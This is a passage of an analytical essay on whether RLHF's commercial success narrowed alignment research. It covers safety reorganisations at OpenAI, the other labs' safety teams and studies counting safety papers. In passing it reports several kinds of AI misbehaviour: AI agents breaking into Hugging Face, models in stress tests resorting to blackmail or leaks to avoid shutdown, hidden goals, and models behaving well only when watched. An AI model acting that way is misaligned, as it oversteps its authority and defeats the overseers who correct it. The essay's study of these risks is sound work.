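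The clearest transfer into product work was that of OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which few people count as a safety team. Its researchers, about 14 in all, shaped how the company's models interact with people. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, moved the team into the much larger Post Training team in August 2025. Model Behavior's researchers were already working on the behaviour of current models, so the move probably changed their research less than it would have changed Superalignment's.

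### Safety moves into research

The largest reorganisation came in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and head of alignment, and made her vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, left the company, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head, reporting to Glaese. Heidecke's work had included evaluations for dangerous capabilities and rule-based rewards, which score a model's answers against written rules during training. Much of this was behavioural training, so Safety Systems had never been equivalent to the Superalignment team.

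Chen gave staff a practical reason for the change in a memo. OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, he wrote, and this made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. He also said that safety staff should be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes the memo from a report in Wired.

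A dispute followed over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, and that the company called this streamlining. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) first repeated the report, then added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

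Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects, but they disagree about whether that arrangement is still a team. Constantin mainly worries that nobody below Jain has to look at all of a model's risks together. However, nobody seems to have lost a job in the change, and in July Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness, hired earlier in the year.

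More senior people left in the same weeks. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Achiam; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. The company's chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer were also leaving as OpenAI prepared to go public, so the number of safety leaders who left is, by itself, weak evidence of how OpenAI treated safety.

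### October 2026

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation into how its AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI said that all three had mishandled sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak said that his job included talking to METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident, but that the company objected to how he did it. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that she had opened one message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over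 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

The researchers' work matters more here than the reasons for their dismissal. Balesni and Korbak had argued since 2025 that companies should preserve the written reasoning that models produce before they answer, because people can read it for signs of bad intentions. In August 2026, Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal that companies should not build models whose reasoning people cannot see. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, according to the Wall Street Journal's account, carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. So more than two years after Superalignment closed, people at OpenAI were still working on how to supervise a model whose outputs they could not judge.

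The safety teams don't seem to have settled how models should be designed. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently changed its models' architecture so that they can do more computation before writing each piece of their reasoning. This appears to make the models more capable, but it may leave less reasoning for people to read. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree that frontier models should stay monitorable, but that this needs an industry-wide commitment.

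David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, resigned from Safety Systems later in the month. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he called for new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds them. Superalignment had been given until 2027 to solve nearly the same problem. OpenAI responded to his complaint about speed by saying that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, but this leaves open who is doing the research he asked for.

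### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has kept research on training methods apart from research on whether they work. In a 2023 statement on safety, it called the work on methods, including RLHF and its own variants, "alignment capabilities" and the work on whether they succeed "alignment science". It compared the first to a blue team, which builds defences, and the second to a red team, which attacks them. Leike's group does alignment science. Chris Olah leads a separate interpretability team, and Amanda Askell works on Claude's character, which is much closer to post-training.

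In 2025 Anthropic's alignment and interpretability teams became more involved with the models the company sells. Starting with Claude Opus 4 in May, the company published an alignment assessment of each major model, based on tests for deception and other hidden problems. Later that year its interpretability researchers examined the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the same kinds of problems. Researchers can therefore affect a commercial model without joining the team that trains it, although testing a nearly finished model gives them less say over how it was made.

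In August 2026, Anthropic said that about 150 product engineers had transferred to security, reliability and privacy. This runs against the general direction that critics describe, but the engineers did not move into alignment research. Security matters to safety because it can keep a dangerous model out of the wrong hands, while reliability and privacy are things paying customers want anyway. Despite the company's separate safety teams, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September because he did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI.

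Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote in a 2024 summary that Anca Dragan led an organisation that included an AGI Safety and Alignment team, which focused on severe risks from future systems, and a Gemini Safety team, which trained the company's current models to behave safely. The AGI team worked on scalable oversight, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities. It grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent in the first part of 2024, while OpenAI was losing people from similar work. Both DeepMind teams were hiring in early 2025.

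Its interpretability researchers did change direction in 2025, when they cut back work on sparse autoencoders, the technique OpenAI had used to find patterns inside GPT-4. They made the change because simpler methods had done better on a practical test, not because they were moving to product work.

All three companies had successful chatbots and used some form of feedback tuning, yet only OpenAI closed its main team for long-term alignment. This suggests that the method's success was not enough to cause the closure, and that OpenAI's leadership, internal conflicts or commercial strategy mattered more. If RLHF did push all three companies toward closing such teams, something else prevented it at the other two. Three companies are a very small sample, though, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly to build a different sort of company.

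### Two readings of integration

Chen argues for placing safety inside research because people who arrive at the end of development can find problems only after others have made the decisions that caused them. A safety researcher who works beside the training team can object to a reward that encourages cheating while it is still easy to change. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* gives both this argument and the reply that an independent team can act as a counterweight to people whose job is to make a model more capable. A separate team can also protect research with no near-term use. Studying how to supervise a model ten years ahead of today's will always seem less urgent than fixing a problem with next month's release, unless the researcher's manager has the job of defending that work.

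Chen's memo fits both arguments, because faster releases are a good reason to involve safety staff earlier and also the pressure most likely to pull those staff away from long-term questions. Gizmodo similarly wrote of Heidecke's exit that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster. Putting current and future safety under one leader doesn't show which argument is right either, since Google DeepMind did the same and its long-term team grew.

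Records of how people spend their time would be more useful. If integration protects long-term research, the people who moved should still be working on the same problems a year or two later, with similar amounts of computing power. Baker and Gao are examples of this at OpenAI, and the departures Goldman listed are counterexamples. Papers alone would be misleading, because a company can restrict publication while the research continues, or publish a backlog after it has stopped.

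Evidence of early influence would be training plans that changed, before the model was finished, because a safety researcher objected. The argument over readable reasoning is a good test because it concerns a design that makes models more capable but might make them harder to supervise. If OpenAI gave up some capability to keep that reasoning readable, this would strongly support Chen's view. If it adopted such designs over the objections of its own alignment staff, being close to the decision would have gained them very little.

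It also matters who decides when safety conflicts with another interest, and whether the losing side can appeal. During the Hugging Face investigation, Glaese wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from outside groups, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry. Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate concern, and any executive might have made the same choice. But Glaese was responsible for both research and safety, so nobody at her level had the job of arguing only for safety. If the roles had been separate, a head of safety could have taken Korbak's argument to Altman or the board as an equal of the head of research.

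Outside evaluators could supply some of the independence that an integrated team lacks, because they don't report to anyone responsible for a launch. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and systems, though not to details of its model architectures, and OpenAI has run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research. These evaluators can check a company's claims about its models, but they can't take over the research Superalignment was set up to do, which needs years of work on methods nobody yet knows how to build.

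## Did alignment research narrow to training models' behaviour?

OpenAI's reorganisations affected one company, but the critics claim that alignment research as a whole has narrowed. The most direct way to test this is to look at what researchers have published. "Narrowing" could mean that they wrote fewer papers on other subjects, or only that those subjects became a smaller share of the total. Suppose a field publishes 50 papers in one year, 15 of them on interpretability, and 1,000 a few years later, 30 of them on interpretability. The share has fallen from 30 per cent to 3 per cent, but the number of interpretability papers has doubled.

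Published papers give little sign that the main alternatives to RLHF shrank. Interpretability and scalable oversight both grew after ChatGPT, and interpretability is the largest safety topic at the main machine learning conferences. But the number of papers on RLHF and related methods grew much faster. Companies also have good reasons not to publish work on their products.

### What three companies published

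Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, placing each in the one category that fitted it best. They included papers that could help developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse, provided the paper appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there. To find papers missing from the websites, they searched for keywords in titles on the preprint server arXiv.

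The largest category, "enhancing human feedback", had 31 papers (39 per cent), followed by interpretability with 19 (24 per cent). Robustness to unusual inputs had ten and safety evaluations had nine. Power-seeking and honesty had three each. Unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, had two, as did safety by design, which looks for safer alternatives to current ways of building AI.

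Only one paper, about 1 per cent, was on model organisms of misalignment. These are models researchers deliberately train to be deceptive or otherwise dangerous, to study the problem and test remedies. The researchers found no papers on the risks of several AI systems interacting and none on control, which means preventing a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned.

These figures come from the corrected version of the study, which the researchers finished in late September 2024 after discovering that faulty code had left out relevant papers. They cover a period that ended more than two years ago, and they can't show a trend because the study pools all 31 months. Feedback's share of the companies' safety papers could have fallen from 60 per cent to 20 per cent over that period, or risen from 20 to 60, and the total might look the same.

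### What "enhancing human feedback" includes

The category that makes up the 39 per cent is broader than RLHF. Delaney and colleagues define it as better ways of using human preferences to train advanced models when people might struggle to judge the outputs. It includes RLHF and AI feedback, but also debate and amplification, two forms of scalable oversight that Irving and Christiano hoped RLHF would lead to.

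The researchers give the Superalignment team's weak-to-strong experiment as an example of this category, although its results cast doubt on RLHF. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong forum post about the study, Delaney confirmed that the category also includes a paper on prover-verifier games, in which one model learns to write solutions that another can check.

The study does not count the papers on each method separately, and how it groups them could affect which topic ranks first. Moving 12 of the 31 papers into a separate category for scalable oversight would leave 19 on feedback tuning, the same number as on interpretability. Moving 13 would make interpretability the companies' largest safety topic.

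Whether those papers should move depends on what the critics object to. Someone who objects to RLHF in particular should move them, because they were attempts to get beyond it. But debate, when developers use it for training, still rewards a model according to a judge's verdict on its outputs, so a critic of behavioural training in general could reasonably leave all 31 papers where they are. That critic could also add the ten papers on robustness, since one common approach to it is adversarial training, which would bring the total to 41 papers, or 51 per cent. If half of the feedback papers moved out instead, the figure would be about 20 per cent.

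The interpretability count is probably too low. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, commented under Stein-Perlman's post that the study had missed about half of the company's output on the subject. He listed three papers and two blog posts of similar quality, plus two papers that would qualify if the study defined interpretability as loosely as it defined human feedback. Delaney replied that neither of the study's searches had found the missing papers, and that adding them afterwards would treat the companies inconsistently.

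That is a fair reason to leave the dataset alone, but it doesn't make the original count right. With all seven items added, interpretability would have 26 of 87 papers (30 per cent) and feedback 31 (36 per cent). Moving six feedback papers to scalable oversight would then put interpretability first. This adjusted count is lopsided too, because nobody searched as carefully for missing feedback papers. A few decisions about which papers to include and how to classify them can reverse the ranking, so it is weak evidence that any one subject dominated.

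### What companies gain from each kind of research

Companies don't publish all their research, so Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful.

RLHF makes a chatbot less likely to insult its users, which protects the company's reputation, and less likely to produce hate speech or advice on committing crimes, which regulators may prohibit. Its biggest benefit is that it makes the model more useful by training it to respond to what people ask for. Debate and amplification offer much less at present, since neither is ready for use in a product. The researchers therefore expected companies to concentrate on the methods in the feedback category that would benefit them soonest. This is close to the critics' argument, but it is a prediction based on incentives, not a finding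 about what companies did.

The commercial case for interpretability is less obvious. Most customers will never notice it, but impressive results help a company recruit, and a better understanding of models may eventually make them easier to improve. Regulation could encourage or discourage this research. If governments require AI decisions to be explainable, a company that understands its models will have an advantage, but a company might also worry that progress in interpretability would bring such rules sooner. The researchers also considered whether the amount of interpretability research simply reflected Anthropic's values and history. They credit the company with 12 of 17 papers, though that passage still uses an older total.

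They expected companies to go on neglecting three areas:

- Model organisms of misalignment, because news that a company has deliberately built a deceptive model could alarm the public. The results might also encourage regulation, or help a court find that the company knew its products could be unsafe.
- Multi-agent safety, because when systems from several companies interact and something goes wrong, it may be hard to tell who is to blame. DeepMind was already doing relevant work that the study's searches had missed.
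- Safety by design, because it is a long-term bet on replacing methods that already work commercially.

They thought research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning would probably grow somewhat. One commenter on LessWrong asked why control was not on the list of neglected areas, given that it had no papers and seemed to offer companies little. According to the study, control doesn't conflict with companies' interests, and companies might take it up if outsiders showed that it worked.

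The prediction about model organisms has not held up well for Anthropic. *A genealogy of AI safety*, one author's timeline of the field up to June 2026, lists a series of projects by the company after the study ended. In March 2025, for example, its researchers reported hiding a goal in a model and testing whether others could find it. In June they published stress tests in which 16 models resorted to blackmail or leaks to avoid a shutdown. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this, since Anthropic researchers had pioneered the approach and might continue despite the incentives. They had deliberately left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis because they could not tell how those values would affect research decisions. The later projects suggest that this omission made the prediction less accurate, at least for Anthropic.

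### Companies and universities

If selling chatbots narrows a company's research, university research should look different. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with research from six American universities. From 9,439 papers on generative AI dated January 2020 to March 2025, they used keywords and a language model to select 1,178 on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. A language model then sorted these into eight categories. For most comparisons, they split credit for a joint paper between institutions according to how many of its authors worked at each.

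The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and their output in both areas accelerated. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at the universities. But the study's "alignment" category covers both efforts to make models helpful and harmless and research on deception, power-seeking and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. A paper on RLHF and a paper on catching a deceptive model could both belong to it, so the companies' focus on alignment doesn't show that they focused on tuning models with feedback.

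Company papers had far more influence than university papers, at least as measured by citations. With credit for joint papers divided, the companies had 1,527 papers on generative AI, cited an average of 78 times each, while the universities had 3,578, cited an average of 22 times each. In research on safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. Differences in topic don't seem to explain the gap. Strauss and colleagues allowed for topic and still found that a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1 per cent.

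The real gap is probably wider, because the data leave out the roughly 13,000 citations to the InstructGPT paper, the one that matters most here. Counting them would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to about 30,700. The researchers do name the paper, along with the 2020 summarisation paper, among the applied alignment research that helped make OpenAI and Anthropic prominent.

A few company papers on feedback may therefore have influenced what many other researchers chose to study, which a count of papers would not show. Citations are an ambiguous measure of this influence, because engineers who use RLHF to build products and have never worked on safety also cite InstructGPT.

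Strauss and colleagues worry mainly about a different gap, the lack of research on what AI systems do once people are using them. Only 4 per cent of all the companies' papers on generative AI (67 of 1,527), not just their safety papers, dealt with what they consider high-risk areas, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright, compared with 6 per cent at the universities. The 4 per cent figure comes from a keyword search of titles and abstracts, which would miss papers that described the same problems in other words.

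Even so, the companies had only about six papers on behavioural risks such as persuasion and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy is especially relevant to RLHF because raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, and training then reinforces such answers.

The researchers blame these gaps partly on commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise harm done by its own products. They also blame what they call "x-risk" ideology, the concern that AI could cause human extinction or something comparably bad. They argue that this concern leads researchers to look for danger in the model itself and neglect how businesses use it.

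This second explanation is almost the reverse of the case against RLHF. Critics of RLHF's success think commerce pulled alignment researchers away from the risks of future AI, whereas Strauss and colleagues think companies give too much attention to those risks and too little to the present effects of their products. Either cause could lead a company to do more alignment and testing before release, so their data can't be used to separate the two causes.

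### The main conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 study, made a much larger count. It used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that had passed peer review since 2019 at the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety and sorted these into 17 topics. The figures for 2026 don't include NeurIPS.

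The table compares the results with those of Delaney and colleagues. The categories only roughly match, and the periods differ.

| Topic | Three companies, January 2022 to July 2024 (80 papers) | Three conferences, 2019 to 2026 (2,328 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 39% | 20% alignment training; 7% scalable oversight |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness | 13% | 13% adversarial robustness; 12% red-teaming |
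| Safety evaluations | 11% | 2% (dangerous capabilities only) |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 2% |
| Control | 0% | 0.4% |

Interpretability has the most papers at the conferences, with 657 to alignment training's 457. Adding the 164 papers on scalable oversight to alignment training, much as Delaney and colleagues did, gives 621, still fewer than interpretability. This is fairly good evidence that behavioural training did not take over published safety research, although the border between safety and neighbouring subjects is vague and another classifier might draw it differently.

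The conference papers also show that little of this research comes from the companies. The study's full-text search for safety organisations and funders found a verified connection in only about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. Together that is at most about one paper in ten, because some papers may have authors from more than one of the companies.

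Counting only the organisation that led each paper changes the ranking. MATS, the research fellowship, comes first with 48 papers, followed by the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. These counts credit Mila more generously than the companies, and the search behind them is estimated to have missed about a tenth of all affiliations.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, far more than any other charitable funder. The Long-Term Future Fund appears in ten and the Future of Life Institute in eight. A funder with such a lead could influence which topics researchers choose, but 120 papers is only about 5 per cent of the total.

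In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to one of these organisations or funders. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text could be retrieved had one. The dedicated safety organisations and their funders were supporting thirty times as many papers, but their share had fallen from 56 to 16 per cent because so many other people had begun to publish on safety. The companies' priorities therefore had a limited direct effect on what appeared at the conferences. Their indirect effect could be larger, since so many researchers cite their papers.

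### Did anything shrink?

Only yearly figures can show whether a subject declined. The conference study gives yearly totals for safety as a whole, and *A genealogy of AI safety* gives yearly counts from keyword searches on arXiv. Its RLHF search also covers reward models and direct preference optimisation, a later method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Year | Safety papers at the conferences | Share of all accepted papers | Safety papers on arXiv | RLHF and related methods on arXiv | Interpretability on arXiv |
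|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 351 | 25 | 69 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 427 | 43 | 81 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 890 | 275 | 125 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 2,191 | 1,010 | 257 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 3,813 | 1,777 | 657 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | – | – | – |

The best evidence for the critics' view comes from the arXiv figures. In 2021 there were almost three papers on interpretability for every one on RLHF and related methods. By 2025 the ratio had reversed. Interpretability's share also fell in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Its papers were equivalent to 20 per cent of all safety papers on arXiv in 2021 and 12 per cent in 2024, before recovering to 17 per cent in 2025. But the number of interpretability papers rose every year, and by 2025 it was more than nine times the 2021 figure.

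CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, studied three areas of AI safety before ChatGPT in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. The areas were robustness, interpretability and reward learning, the wider family that includes RLHF. Robustness and interpretability were growing much faster than reward learning, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. That clearly changed afterwards, most likely because of the success of InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

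The change may reflect developments in machine learning in general more than choices by alignment researchers. *A genealogy of AI safety* argues that RLHF papers multiplied because the method had become standard practice and was no longer a safety topic. On this view, most of the 1,777 papers from 2025 came from people who would never have worked on interpretability or debate, so the papers took nothing away from those subjects. Critics and defenders disagree about whether improving RLHF is still alignment research. If it isn't, most of these papers shouldn't be counted, and most of the apparent narrowing disappears.

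The counts are rough, because a keyword search picks up papers that only mention a term and misses those that use a different one. The conference data provide an independent check. The conferences accepted 114 safety papers across all topics from 2019 to 2022, so at least 543 of the 657 interpretability papers must have come later.

A similar calculation shows that scalable oversight had at least 103 papers between 2023 and 2026, compared with at most about 61 in the previous four years. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, so scalable oversight could have accounted for no more than half of the 105 safety papers from those years. The upper limit of 61 also counts all nine safety papers from 2019. Both subjects grew while RLHF was becoming a commercial success.

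Agent foundations research is more likely to have really declined. It tries to work out mathematically what an intelligent agent is and how it would reason, without depending on any particular technology. The conferences accepted a total of only 27 papers on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), historically one of its main supporters, had moved away from it by 2024, and Delaney and colleagues quote the institute as increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. *A genealogy of AI safety* adds that donors lost interest once progress seemed to depend on experiments with large language models.

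Neither explanation mentions RLHF, which was at most one of several reasons why language models became so important.

In the same timeline, foundations and strategy, a group that includes agent foundations and philosophical work on global risks, made up 67 per cent of the events recorded for 2005–2013 but 6 per cent of those for 2024 to mid-2026. These shares exaggerate the decline, because the number of events went from roughly six out of nine to roughly five out of about 82, and the late period is much shorter. The timeline is also a poor measure of research, because its events depend on what one person looked for.

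### Work that never becomes a paper

Many alignment researchers distrust paper counts. Stein-Perlman called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality. In a comment on his post, Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the main paper on control, agreed that it was a bad strategy and guessed that research outside the companies had probably contributed more to safety overall. One successful debate experiment might matter more than fifty small improvements to a reward model, or less than a single improvement that everyone adopted.

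Looking at what companies publish on their own websites doesn't solve the problem. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 entries in Google DeepMind's index of papers, then used a language model to judge from the titles alone whether each was about safety. The share about safety fell over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI.

The method is too weak to support a comparison between companies, as its author partly admits. An entry in an index of papers is not equivalent to a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI's 59 posts cover about ten years, so a few of them can change the trend. Anthropic's share could have fallen because its product teams began to post more. The count also doesn't distinguish between kinds of safety research, so it couldn't show narrowing even if every title were classified correctly.

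Some safety research is hard to count because it never becomes a paper. Arb Research, which reviewed the field in 2025, admitted that it had mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", the sort that people can already write up. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, which companies publish about new models and which often describe tests for dangerous behaviour. All these counts also omit companies' confidential investigations and early ideas that circulate in private documents.

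The largest gap, and the one that matters most to the critics' claim, is product work. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing research that makes a model both safer and more capable can help a company's competitors. Improvements to feedback tuning fit that description almost perfectly, whereas publishing interpretability research poses few problems. Companies may also withhold details of defences that attackers could learn to defeat, or not bother to write a paper. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and suggest that competition and the company's move towards products partly explain the drop.

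If this is right, published papers make companies' research look less focused on feedback than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that the three companies published four-fifths of their interpretability projects but only a fifth of their feedback projects. The 19 interpretability papers in the 2024 study would then represent about 24 projects, and the 31 feedback papers would represent 155. Feedback projects would outnumber interpretability projects by more than six to one, even though the ratio among published papers is less than two to one. The true rates aren't public, and many of the unpublished projects might belong to engineers who had never done alignment research. Those projects would show how much the product teams had grown, but very little about what alignment researchers had given up.

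## Is improving RLHF still alignment research when companies would pay for it anyway?

Whether RLHF papers count as alignment research depends on what "alignment" means, and the meaning has changed. In 2018, Christiano defined it as the problem of getting an AI to try to do what a human wants, so any method that solved that problem would have counted. Many researchers now use the word for a group of training methods.

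*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes part of this change. Researchers who work on language once used "alignment" for matching corresponding items, such as the words of a Chinese sentence and its English translation. Now they mostly mean making a model's outputs fit human expectations, and the textbook teaches two ways to do this, training on example answers and training on human preferences. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes alignment more narrowly still, as optimising a model on human preference feedback. It adds a separate category, "safety alignment", partly because people can easily undo general alignment by training the model further.

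A better reward model is alignment research by definition if alignment means preference training, but if it means Christiano's problem, researchers have to explain which unwanted behaviour the model prevents and how much that behaviour matters.

Not everyone uses the narrow sense. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also counts evaluating and governing AI systems as alignment, though it agrees that researchers increasingly treat a broad goal as a practical engineering problem. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes the gap between the two senses. Safety researchers warn of AI systems that could seize power grids or kill most of humanity, but research on "value alignment" mainly involves fine-tuning models towards preferences such as helpfulness and rarely defines what a value is.

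### Christiano's warning about inoffensive chatbots

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Christiano argued that alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. He worked on it mainly because he thought AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, and he put the total risk at 10 to 20 per cent. He favoured trying alignment methods on existing models because they often do things their designers don't want, which gives researchers real failures to study. He was especially interested in honesty, which will become harder to train once models make claims that people can't check.

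Companies were using alignment methods to make their chatbots extremely cautious. He worried that people who found those chatbots annoying might come to think alignment meant making AI inoffensive, and then turn against the whole field, including its efforts to stop AI from killing everyone.

Christiano separated the ability to control a model from decisions about how to use that control. Suppose one company trains its chatbot to refuse every question about elections, and another trains its chatbot to answer them. If both models do what their developers decided, alignment has worked equally well, and a user who hates the refusals is objecting to a company policy. Christiano had views on such policies, but he didn't think it was his job as an alignment researcher to promote them. The one decision he wanted to influence was whether developers deploy systems that carry a significant risk of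 killing everyone.

Some of Christiano's readers thought the confusion had already begun. One wrote that alignment had turned into making AI express the correct politics. Christiano answered that this was wrong even about the work on ChatGPT, where honesty and helpfulness each mattered more than politics. Another reader wanted OpenAI to state prominently that it had aligned ChatGPT to raters it chose, so that frustrated users would blame the company and not the idea of steering a model.

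A more serious objection was that alignment in Christiano's sense gives power to whoever designs the AI, so people might reasonably dislike the technical work as well as the policies. Christiano doubted that anyone could invent a technique for making AI serve humanity's overall values that couldn't also make it serve a smaller group's. He thought people with this worry should oppose harmful uses of AI, or AI development itself, rather than alignment research.

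### Casper's reply

Stephen Casper, who works mainly on interpretability, agreed with the warning but thought safety researchers should pay much more attention to present-day AI. His examples went far beyond chatbots and included self-driving cars, recommender systems, weapons and discrimination. He argued that these problems matter even if they will never cause extinction, and that solving them would produce tools and laws that people could adapt later. For example, a safe self-driving car needs a reliable way to detect unfamiliar situations, and laws about discriminatory AI could make it harder to release riskier systems.

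He also thought that the field needed allies, and that safety researchers who ignored people working on present harms were causing a bigger backlash than inoffensive chatbots would. He called this overwhelmingly clear, but the only direct evidence he gave was several recent conversations with people who felt dismissed. One reader countered that siding with critics of biased AI would put off the engineers who build the systems.

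Christiano accepted most of Casper's claims, but he wanted people to judge his research by its purpose. He was working on mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model produces an answer for an unusual internal reason. He hoped it would catch a model that tells people what they would believe instead of what is true, or one that behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. Neither problem is likely to be serious in a self-driving car, whose makers can find out what was really on the road. Anyone who judged his research as a contribution to road safety would find it absurdly roundabout, and trying to satisfy that person would make the research worse. He also thought it would be slightly dishonest to accept support from people who misunderstood his work.

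Casper doubted that the two purposes differed so much, because any misaligned model must misbehave on some inputs, and a tool that finds well-hidden faults should find ordinary ones too. Another commenter offered a lie detector for AI as a counterexample. It wouldn't help with a self-driving car that crashes, because the car lacks the ability to drive safely rather than concealing it. Casper replied that the method behind such a detector could probably detect other things as well. They nearly agreed that improving the general method helps everyone, while refining it to catch lies helps only with models that could lie.

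RLHF research similarly includes both general methods and data for specific goals. A more stable training algorithm could help with almost any goal, while 50,000 comparisons of how friendly a chatbot sounds only help make it sound friendlier. Casper's argument is therefore stronger for work on methods than for most of the preference data that companies pay for.

### "The Artificiality of Alignment"

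Jessica Dai, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, was much more critical in an October 2023 essay. It first appeared in the magazine Reboot and is best known in The Gradient's version, *The Artificiality of Alignment*. She argued that because companies need to make money, alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise". She thought RLHF was almost perfectly designed for improving products, and compared it to the focus groups companies have long used to test what customers like.

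OpenAI and Anthropic trained their chatbots to be helpful, harmless and honest. These may be reasonable aims for a chatbot, but one of her objections was that it is easier to choose values for a generally useful product than values that would prevent a catastrophe. It is also easier to average people's opinions than to deal with their disagreements.

Dai's other objection was that preference training changes how a chatbot sounds more than what it can do or what it has learned. She asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. One called her Mei Ling and the other Mei Chen, and both described her as shy, studious and diligent. The models' developers had trained them to avoid slurs, but this hadn't removed the stereotype. Two answers prove little, but Dai also noticed that some of the principles used to train Claude were about which response "indicates"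 or "implies" good goals, and a model could satisfy such a principle by appearing to have good goals.

Dai found it a suspicious coincidence that the main directions in alignment research were so good for business. But she didn't want the companies to stop, and she conceded that their methods might reduce concrete harms and that a company might both sell a product and prevent a catastrophe. She also noted that many people who worry about extinction share her concern about the companies' focus on products.

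The coincidence is weaker evidence than she suggests, because a method that gets a model to do what people want will nearly always make the model more useful. Christiano and his colleagues also proposed RLHF for simulated robots, years before companies had chatbots to sell. Her argument works better as a claim about which research companies chose to fund. Researchers had proposed several approaches to alignment, and companies put the most money and staff into the one that customers noticed. She and Christiano largely agree about how RLHF could fail. He has long expected simple RLHF to fail when human judges can't evaluate the consequences of what a model does, which could let a model look good to them when it isn't.

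### Character training

In *Crafting Model Character and Products*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert describes much the same overlap between alignment and product design, but he doesn't treat it as a scandal. He discusses character training, the part of post-training that gives a model its personality. Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3 in 2024, hoping to make the model more curious, open-minded and thoughtful.

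In the process Amanda Askell has described, the developers write down a trait, and the model generates questions that would bring it out. The model then answers them and ranks its answers by how well they show the trait. The rest resembles Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with AI feedback based on written principles. No person compares the answers, but researchers check closely how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

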